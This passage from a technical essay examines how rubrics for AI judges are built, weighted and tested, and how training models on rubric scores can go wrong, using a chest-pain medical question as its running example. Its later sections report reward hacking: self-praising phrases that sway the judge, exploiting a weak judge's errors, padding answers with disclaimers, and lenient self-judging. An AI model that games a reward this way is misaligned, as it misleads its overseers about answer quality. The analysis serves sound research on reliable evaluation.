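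In another published example, the rubric got worse as it grew. A user wanted an email selling a website-speed service to shop owners, as short as possible and focused on the money the owners would gain. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical detail unrelated to the benefits. The final one has 30, which call for an analogy, case studies, industry statistics, dollar amounts, a free audit and a description of the technical tools. The word limit is gone, only one vague criterion covers brevity, and the criterion on technical tools rewards much of what the earlier ban was meant to keep out. An email that did what the user asked would fail most of this rubric. Similarly, a rubric for a trick question about counting apples ended up with two criteria on storytelling.

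Shen and colleagues call this over-decomposition, meaning that the criteria begin to track incidental features of the sample answers instead of things people care about. They rely on the duplicate filter and the stopping rule to limit it, but these evidently don't always work.

The rule for splitting can also break up a criterion that is easy to meet, even when it is the most important one. If all eight sample answers send the person with chest pain to hospital, the procedure treats that criterion as too coarse and splits it into finer ones. The model is instructed to preserve critical information when it splits a criterion, but the lost word limit shows that it may not. An author should therefore keep any criterion that would settle the decision if an answer failed it, even if no sample answer does.

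Packing several demands into one criterion is a mistake that can look like an improvement. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* describes an experiment that damaged 60 human-written rubrics in controlled ways. Merging criteria raised their average measured relevance, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Anyone who shortens a rubric by keeping the criteria that look most relevant may therefore end up with a few overloaded ones that a judge can't answer with yes or no.

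### Dropping criteria that point the wrong way

Some criteria give the worse answer a higher score. Shen and colleagues looked for these without human labels by comparing answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. They discarded any criterion on which Llama's answer scored higher.

The filter needs few resources, but it assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, an honest admission of uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend switching the filter off there or comparing several strong models. The chest-pain question is one such case. A strong model may well write a longer answer that adds advice on diet and smoking. The filter would then keep a criterion that rewards the extra advice and might remove one that rewards getting to the point.

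If people have already chosen the better of two answers, a rubric's author can test a criterion against their choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for pictures that AI models generate from text. A model sees two pictures and the human preference, and writes a small rubric that explains the preference. A second model call checks whether the rubric picks the picture that people chose. If it doesn't, the model revises the rubric up to five times, and the procedure discards it if it still fails. About 87% of the rubrics pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% are discarded.

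Such a high pass rate suggests that the test is lenient. A model that is told which picture won can nearly always produce a reason for the choice, and the test uses the same pair that the reason was based on. Trying each rubric on pairs that the model that wrote it hasn't seen would be more demanding.

### Dropping duplicates

Recursive Rubric Decomposition also uses a model to filter out duplicates. It rejects a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if the two are opposites. The search for new criteria ends after 15 rejections. The email rubric still had two criteria about better search engine rankings after this filter, so a human author should also read the final list.

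Shen and colleagues tested the effect of a longer search by varying the number of rejections allowed. When they raised the limit from 15 to 20, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with weights that correct for correlation between criteria. This fits the theory that a longer list hurts when nothing controls how much overlapping criteria count. The evidence is weak, though, because the 3.7-point drop is only about 13 pairs of answers, and accuracy did not change steadily across the other settings. The limit of 15, which they used everywhere else, was also the best of the four they tried on this benchmark, so the headline figure may be slightly too high.

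### Setting weights

Shen and colleagues tried three ways to weight the refined criteria. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o reached 70.0% accuracy with equal weights, 72.4% with weights that a model chose, and 73.3% with the weights that correct for correlation. The last two results differ by only about three pairs, but the three methods ranked in the same order on a second benchmark with 10,200 pairs (71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%). The order also held on both benchmarks when the judge was Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Weighting therefore matters, but it changed accuracy by only two to four points on these tests.

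One might expect experts to do better than any formula, since they know what the task requires. The *Hitchhikers Guide* tested this on its 60 rubrics, half from a collection of professional tasks called GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Human experts had written the rubrics and set the weights. A panel of five then voted on whether each criterion was essential. If $n$ of $N$ panel members vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

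$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2},$$

a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for job tests. It is +1 if everyone calls the criterion essential and −1 if nobody does.

The experts' weights correlated only modestly with the panel's votes, with an average rank correlation of 0.195 (1 would mean that both put the criteria in the same order). In 12 rubrics, the panel rated every criterion the same, so there was no order to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, meaning the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel found less necessary.

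But GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, such as a paramedic and a cardiologist for a task on emergency heart care. They share one model's blind spots, so their votes are much weaker evidence than those of five independent experts. A negative correlation shows that the rubric's author and GPT-5.5 disagreed about priorities, but the study can't show which was right. With few criteria and only six possible vote counts, some correlations will also come out negative by chance. The finding is a good reason to have a second person review the weights, but it does not establish that a fifth of expert rubrics give more weight to less important criteria.

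A more worrying result from the same study depends less on exact rankings. In each rubric, the researchers took the criteria that most of the panel called essential and picked the one with the least weight. An answer that failed only that criterion would keep, on average, 95% of its score. Reading the criteria more carefully would not reveal this problem. When the researchers shifted weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing the wording, 16 of their 17 measures of rubric quality did not change. Rubric writers need to check the weights separately, for instance by calculating the score of an answer with one serious fault.

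### Difficulty and the power to discriminate

Exam designers have a method for deciding which questions to keep, called item response theory. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied it to rubrics by treating each criterion as an exam question and each answer as a candidate. Answer $i$ has an unknown quality $z_i$. Criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and the chance that the answer meets the criterion is

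$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty passes half the time. The larger the discrimination, the more sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

From this one can calculate how much a verdict reveals about quality. With $u = a_j(z_i - b_j)$ and $\phi$ for the normal density, the information is

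$$I_j(z_i) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,(1-\Phi(u))}.$$

For a criterion with discrimination 1, the information is 0.64 when the criterion's difficulty matches the answer's quality and 0.13 when it is two units too easy. Doubling the discrimination raises the peak to 2.55 but lowers the information two units away to about 0.002. A criterion with high discrimination is therefore very informative about answers near its level, but almost useless for answers far from it. The best choice of criteria depends on the answers the judge will grade, so it changes as models improve.

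Many criteria are too easy or too hard for the answers they grade. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every answer in a group responding to one question. When the score is a simple sum of points, those criteria take up a judge's time without affecting how the answers rank.

An exam board can estimate difficulty and discrimination from thousands of earlier candidates, but a new rubric has no such history. Yazdani and colleagues trained a network to predict both from the wording of the question and the criterion, and updated it as verdicts came in. Predicted difficulty matched measured difficulty only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48. Estimating discrimination separately for each criterion barely improved the model's ability to predict a hidden verdict from the others. On a scale where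 guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, the model scored 79.5, compared with 79.4 when every criterion had the same discrimination.

The method can also choose which criteria to apply when using the full rubric is impractical. It picks the most informative criterion for the current group of answers, gets the verdicts, updates its estimates of quality and picks again. On answers from trained models, this procedure could skip 21% of the criteria, compared with 10% for random selection, and still produce a training signal that correlated at 0.95 with the one from the full rubric. But the judge had to apply the remaining four fifths or so, which suggests that most criteria added some information that the others didn't.

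All of this assumes that the criteria in a rubric measure one shared quality and that, once this quality is known, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Yazdani and colleagues tested the second assumption. The shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between criteria, and the rest was concentrated in pairs with similar wording, so similar wording is a useful sign of duplication.

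The first assumption is the more dangerous one for safety. The item response model estimates quality from the verdicts, so a criterion discriminates well if its verdicts agree with those of the other criteria, whether or not those are right. In the long chest-pain rubric, 12 of the 16 criteria concern things like tone and layout, so the estimated quality would mostly reflect polish, and the criterion on emergency care could look poor because some polished answers fail it. Item response theory can help choose among criteria that grade degrees of the same thing, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to keep a criterion that can reject an answer on its own.

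### Testing on held-out pairs

In the final step, a judge applies the rubric to pairs of answers where the better one is known. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Their second benchmark, PPE, is the set of 10,200 pairs already mentioned, which come from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
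|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights corrected for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

On JudgeBench, criteria written from the question alone did worse than random guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, because an answer wins only if its score is strictly higher, and general criteria that both answers meet don't produce a winner.

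Shen and colleagues' results give some support to both broad checking and selection. The best rubrics had nearly three times as many criteria as the first drafts and beat every shorter alternative in all four columns. But the extra criteria had to be based on real answers and pass two filters, and rubrics written without sample answers did more harm than good. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, showing the rubric writer sample answers added 23.9 points, splitting and filtering the criteria added 3.2, and better weights added 3.3. On PPE, the same three steps added 9.5, 6.5 and 2.5 points. The list grew from about 7 to about 20 criteria during the splitting and filtering, and Shen and colleagues did not test splitting without filtering. Their results show that a longer list can be better, but not how much of the gain comes from its length.

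*Auto-Rubric as Reward* comes closer to varying quantity alone. Its judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images, and the test used a large set of human choices between two pictures. Without a rubric, the judge agreed with people 67.2% of the time. When the researchers generated 1, 5, 10 or 20 candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, accuracy rose to 69.8%, 70.2%, 72.1% and 74.4%. Of the 4.6-point gain between one candidate and 20, 4.2 points came from going beyond five.

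These numbers count candidate criteria, which the judge did not score separately. A model merged all the candidates that had passed the check into a single structured rubric, and the judge used that rubric to give one overall verdict. More candidates gave the merging model more to choose from. The experiment therefore supports searching broadly for criteria and then consolidating them, but it provides little evidence about adding up 20 separate verdicts.

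The content of the rubric also had a larger effect than the number of candidates. When the researchers showed the rubric's author some examples of human preferences with the reasons for them, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.0%. Most of that gain came from making the judge less sensitive to the order of the pictures. Without a rubric, the judge was right 84.5% of the time with the pictures in their original order, but only 49.9% of the time when they were swapped. The ordinary rubric raised accuracy on the swapped pictures to 54.4%, and the one based on human examples raised it to 79.8%.

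A third experiment removed criteria instead of adding them. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of rubrics for text answers, most of which had at least seven criteria. They deleted one to three criteria at random from each training example and retrained the model that judges answers. Its accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions and never changed by more than 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria are redundant.

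That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. Removing three of seven criteria at random removes the most important one 43% of the time, and it is hard to believe that none of those losses mattered. More likely, the retrained model learned what people prefer from the labelled pairs and barely depended on the rubric. Accuracy also started above 95%, so the criteria could add little. The experiment suggests that this model could do without a few randomly chosen criteria, but it doesn't show that a rubric's author can safely delete any few.

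Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence for selecting criteria from a second experiment, which compared ways of writing rubrics. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B judged 76.4% of pairs correctly without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a model that had learned to write them in one step, and 85.8% with rubrics from a model that had learned from comparisons. In those comparisons, a larger model first listed the strengths and faults of both answers, quoting evidence, and then wrote a few criteria that explained the difference. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small errors and resist attractive formatting, the one-step rubrics raised accuracy by 0.3 points and the comparison-based rubrics by 11.4.

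In one example, the request was for a summary of a company's website. Without a rubric, the judge preferred a long answer with headings and lists that broke off mid-sentence. The rubric for this comparison had just two criteria, that the summary must be complete and that it must not contain structure nobody asked for. With it, the judge chose the short, complete answer. The rubric's author can write such specific criteria because they read both answers first. These criteria suit a comparison between two answers, but they can't serve as a fixed standard for thousands of future answers.

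The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because each tested a different change. Shen and colleagues summed separate verdicts on each criterion, so every useless criterion added noise, and filtering and weighting mattered. The picture study had a model condense the candidate criteria before the judge saw them, which removes much of the risk of starting with a broad set. Liu and colleagues deleted criteria from the training data of a judge that already scored nearly perfectly on its test. None of the studies supports a particular number of criteria. The most consistent finding is that criteria are better when their author has seen real answers, and better still when the author knows which answers people preferred and why.

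### A rubric for the chest-pain answer

For the person whose chest has felt tight for half an hour, the rubric's author could start with a physician's reference answer and a set of sample answers. If the samples come only from good models, nearly all will recommend emergency care, and the author will see few, if any, examples of the failure that matters most. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested judges by taking answers that medical practitioners had approved and making them worse. Here, an edit could change "call an ambulance now" to "see your doctor tomorrow if it hasn't passed" and leave the rest unchanged.

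Comparing such pairs leads to a better criterion on emergency care. An answer can mention the emergency number but later suggest waiting, so the criterion should also require that nothing in the answer suggests waiting. How to get help should be a separate criterion, because an answer can correctly urge emergency care but give a number that doesn't work in the person's country.

Most of the 12 extra criteria in the long rubric can be dropped. The criteria on diet and smoking reward advice that delays the one instruction the person needs. Those on disclaimers and sources do little to separate a safe answer from a dangerous one. Length and layout overlap with the criterion on whether a frightened reader could follow the answer. Sympathy can stay, with a small weight.

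| Criterion | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care now and never suggests waiting | rejects if failed | none |
| Contains no advice that could cause harm | rejects if failed | none |
| Says how to get help, with an emergency number that works where the person is | adds to the score | 1.0 |
| Opens with the instruction, in words a frightened reader can follow | adds to the score | 0.7 |
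| Names the symptoms that make the situation dangerous | adds to the score | 0.7 |
| Acknowledges the person's fear in a sentence at most | adds to the score | 0.3 |

The weights for essential, important and optional criteria come from Gunjal and colleagues. A safe answer without a usable number scores 63%, and one that lacks only the sympathetic sentence scores 89%, which seems about right. An answer that recommends waiting gets no score, however well it does on the other criteria.

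Testing the rubric requires two sets of held-out answer pairs. The first pairs approved answers with dangerous edits of them, to check that the two rejecting criteria reject the edits and pass the originals. Those two criteria should stay in the rubric even if every answer from the current model passes them. The second set tests the four weighted criteria on pairs of safe answers, where a physician has chosen the better answer in each pair. The author can restore a discarded criterion and check whether the rubric's scores match the physician's choices more often. With 200 such pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a criterion that greatly reduces accuracy, but not to choose between weights of 0.7 and 0.5 for naming the symptoms.

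## Training a model on rubric scores

A criterion that is harmless in grading can do harm once the rubric's scores become a training reward.

### From a score to a reward

All the rubric experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A judge scores each answer with verdicts $g_k$ and weights $w_k$ as in grading, except that criteria describing faults have negative weights. A typical reward is

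$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. GRPO then turns the reward $R_j$ of each answer into an advantage, the distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

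A criterion that every answer in the group meets has no effect on the update, just as it has none on a ranking. But because training divides by the standard deviation, a trivial criterion can determine the whole update on a question when the answers tie on everything else. Suppose that 16 answers to the chest-pain question all recommend emergency care and get the same verdicts on the long rubric, except that only eight include a disclaimer. The rewards of the two sets of answers differ by only 1/16, which would be six percentage points in grading, yet their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if eight answers had met every criterion and eight had met none.

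Training also favors whatever raises the score most cheaply. Developers often add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chasing the Tail*, the best possible model under reward $r$ is then

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. For example, if a model was ten times as likely to add a stock disclaimer as to discuss the person's symptoms, it will still be that much likelier to add the disclaimer if both earn the same point.

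Reward hacking means raising the score a model is trained on without improving at what the score is meant to measure. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers. A phrase such as "The following advice is the most relevant" often convinced the judge that the advice was relevant.

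### Two older warnings

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes a similar problem in pay. A worker divides attention among several tasks to maximize expected pay minus the cost of effort. In the main version of the model, that cost depends only on total attention. If one task earns a bonus and another earns nothing because nobody can measure it, moving an hour from the second to the first raises pay without raising the cost of effort. The worker therefore neglects the second task.

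Holmström and Milgrom showed that when a job involves several tasks, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even if one of the tasks can be measured well. More generally, the incentive for one task should be weaker if the other tasks competing for the worker's attention are hard to measure. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

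Some qualities of a language model's answer compete with each other, even though the model doesn't have to divide its time between them as a worker would. Each added fact makes the answer longer and could be wrong. Rewarding completeness when no criterion measures accuracy may therefore be worse than rewarding neither. This risk can justify either adding a criterion for accuracy or giving completeness less weight.

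*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a more direct case for coverage. In the paper's model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward includes only $J < L$ of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

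Their example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. The best feed sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the reward includes only $J$ of the attributes, each of those rises to $10/\sqrt{J}$ and the others fall to zero, so the total is $10\sqrt{J}$. That is 10 with one attribute in the reward, 14.1 with two and 17.3 with three.

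Each attribute added to the reward helps here, but covering nearly all of them is not always safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that omitting a single attribute can push total value below any given level, if that attribute can fall far enough and gains in the others can't make up for the loss indefinitely. They suggest using a reward that accounts for the full state of the world, or one that the person keeps updating.

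The argument assumes that the optimizer's reward measures each included attribute perfectly and that the person values each one for its own sake. A criterion for something valued only as a means to an end breaks the second assumption. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a large reward $M$ at its final goal, but going there commits it to a long time elsewhere. If the agent also receives $M/20$ at a stage on the way, it maximizes its reward by staying at that stage permanently. A chest-pain rubric that gives points for follow-up questions could have this effect, since the questions matter only for the recommendation they lead to.

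### Exploiting the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests how these problems arise in practice. It distinguishes two ways a model's score can rise without its answers improving. The model can exploit the judge's errors to get credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or it can meet the criteria and still write worse answers because the rubric leaves something out.

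The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not influence training.

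To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved versions of the model) 25 training steps apart. Let $N_{ik} = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ on question $i$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{ik} = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited weight that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}.$$

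The first row of the table gives each judge's agreement with the panel's majority before training. The last row gives the change in overall quality, on a seven-point scale, according to a judge that did not have the rubric.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
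| Exploitation rate | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the panel eventually rejected about two thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine and three quarters in science. In medical runs with the same judge and versions of the model two and four times as large, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models wrote better answers, but the judge's new credits were just as unreliable.

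These rates are conservative in one way, because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member dissents. But part of the rise may not be exploitation. A model's answers vary, so verdicts flip between checkpoints even after it has stopped improving. As real improvements run out, mistakes will make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the model learns nothing more about the judge's weaknesses.

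Results on HealthBench, an outside test that scores medical answers with rubrics that physicians wrote, support the main conclusion. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score. Training with a weak judge can therefore still improve a model, but the improvement eventually stops.

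Testing a judge on ordinary answers gives little idea of how much a model will exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with human experts on a separate set of answers. In medicine, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The strong judge did about as well as the panel members. Yet training with the weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as training with the strong one.

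Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Another 35% were for things the answer had left unsaid. The remaining 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The first mistake is easy to make with one criterion in the short chest-pain rubric, which requires both an explanation of how to get help and an emergency number that works where the person is. A judge might credit an answer that explains how to get help but gives the wrong country's number.

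Grading every checkpoint with a panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how probable those answers were for the same model with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together. This measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's own score couldn't be used this way because it kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

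### Exploiting the rubric

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

After training, the judges without a rubric rated the model's answers, on the seven-point scale, 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

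The size of this disagreement depends partly on the judges' instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to count false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had encouraged. No human readers compared the two models overall. On HealthBench questions, the drop in overall quality was much smaller, at 0.24 points.

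A plausible explanation is that the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier for a rubric's author to list the facts a good answer should contain than to list every way an answer could mislead.

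During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The gains on presence criteria are consistent with a model learning to earn the easiest points first. Success rose by 35 percentage points on criteria for safety disclaimers but by only 13 on criteria for specific factual claims. Disclaimers are easier because the same stock sentence can earn the point on almost any question, whereas a factual claim has to be correct for the particular question.

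This evidence is correlational. For the same question, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also tended to give longer answers with more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, not less reliable ones. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics, which would be the direct test. The weights could be the cause, but GRPO or the judges' bias toward long answers could also contribute.

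### Partial credit

A long rubric can give a dangerous answer nearly full marks, and in training those marks become a reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) works out when the benefits of this partial credit outweigh its drawbacks. An answer succeeds only if it meets all $K$ requirements on a checklist, but the reward is the share of requirements that the judge accepts. Averaging reduces the noise from the judge's verdicts, to a variance of at most $1/(4K)$ if the errors are independent, but it also gives failed answers some reward.

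Consider a failed answer that meets a share $\Delta$ of the requirements. Let $q$ be the judge's catch rate when it gives one verdict on the whole answer. On single requirements, let $q'$ be its catch rate and $\alpha'$ its informedness. For this answer, the checklist is sure to give at least as accurate a training signal as the single verdict if

$$(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; 1 - q.$$

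Dash and colleagues measured these quantities for GPT-OSS-20B and found $q = 0.66$, $q' = 0.72$ and $\alpha' = 0.59$. With four requirements, the condition then holds for failed answers that meet up to 41% of them. With an unlimited number, the limit rises only to 51%, so a longer checklist cannot remove the bias in favor of near misses. The checklist may still help above these limits, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, a dangerous chest-pain answer that meets 15 of 16 criteria is far above both limits.

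The experiments used instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned word, so the true success rate was known. Command R7B, the small Cohere model being trained, initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a test of such instructions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on checklists raised the score to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% when the judge gave one verdict on the whole answer. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better (85.6% against 85.0%). Splitting a judgment into parts helps most when the judge has trouble assessing the whole answer.

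The content of the checklist mattered more than the size of the judge. In a shorter set of runs, the model reached 85.9% with the smaller judge and checklists of the true requirements, 84.0% with the larger judge and checklists written by another AI model, and 75.1% with the smaller judge and checklists from Command R7B itself.

A reward can limit partial credit by giving a full point only for complete success and scaling down all other scores. Dash and colleagues use such a reward when a model judges its own answers. With a scaling factor of 0.5, the answer that meets 15 of 16 criteria would earn 0.47 instead of 0.94. Self-judging also needs other safeguards, because a model can raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Without those safeguards, the judge drifted toward accepting everything, and the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

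### Errors among the best answers

A near miss does so much harm because training concentrates the model's output on high-scoring answers. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1. By the formula for the best possible model, 63% of the trained model's answers would come from what used to be the top-scoring tenth, and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. A bad answer that scores near the top therefore becomes common, and mistakes in ranking low-scoring answers hardly matter.

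Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubrics should above all separate excellent answers from very good ones. They had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric, compare two answers that scored well, and add or refine criteria to capture the difference. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 refined the rubric to require a mention of urgent imaging, which only one answer included. The table shows how models trained on different rubrics performed. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model being trained, and the other scores come from professional benchmarks with rubrics written by experts.

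| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

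GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses used to calculate win rates, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark gains are smaller but depend less on GPT-4.1. In longer runs, models trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Models trained on the best rubrics also got worse, but later.

The explanation is less certain than the results. On pairs of strong answers, the first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. Using four pairs of answers from the better model raised agreement to 49.2%, and using four pairs from several models raised it to 47.9%. The more varied pairs led to a better model after training, even though they gave slightly lower accuracy among the best answers. Ranking the best answers correctly therefore seems to matter, but other factors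 must matter too.

### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can describe only the faults its author expects, and the model may develop others. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

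The OnlineRubrics method looks for such differences at every training step. For each question, a model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and removes duplicates, leaving about eight to add to the human-written ones.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the training update is at most

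$$\sqrt{E\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1,$$

where the first factor depends on the model and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Each missing criterion that someone adds lowers the bound. This is another argument for coverage, but it assumes that every added criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. A criterion that doesn't belong adds an error of its own.

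OnlineRubrics improved on fixed human rubrics, but by less than it first appears. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 46.4% when trained with fixed human rubrics and 55.0% with OnlineRubrics. After a correction for answer length, the rates were 28.0% and 30.4%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer. Adding a fixed set of general requirements to the human rubrics worked about as well as OnlineRubrics, at 30.3% after the correction. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, OnlineRubrics did better, with a win rate of 56.5% against 53.8% with the general requirements and 52.4% with the human rubrics alone.

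In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised rubrics while training a small model to write research reports with cited sources. Another model first searched the web and wrote criteria that stayed in place throughout training. At each step, it then compared several new reports and added criteria for strengths the rubric had missed and for faults that were becoming more common. For example, the small model could raise its score for accurate citations by copying passages word for word, and a negative criterion can penalize that.

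Shao and colleagues keep the list short by deleting any added criterion on which all current reports get the same score, then keeping the remaining ones whose scores vary most. This saves computation, but if the model later starts to fail a deleted criterion, the reward won't penalize the failure until another comparison reveals it. The criteria written before training are not deleted, so safety requirements belong among them.

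Revising the rubrics raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gain grew as training went on. This is small compared with the whole effect of training on rubrics, which raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The quality of the first rubric also mattered. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, criteria written after a web search raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, while using one general rubric for all questions left it almost unchanged at 54.8.

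### Training on the chest-pain rubric

Someone who wants to train a model on the short chest-pain rubric can take four precautions.

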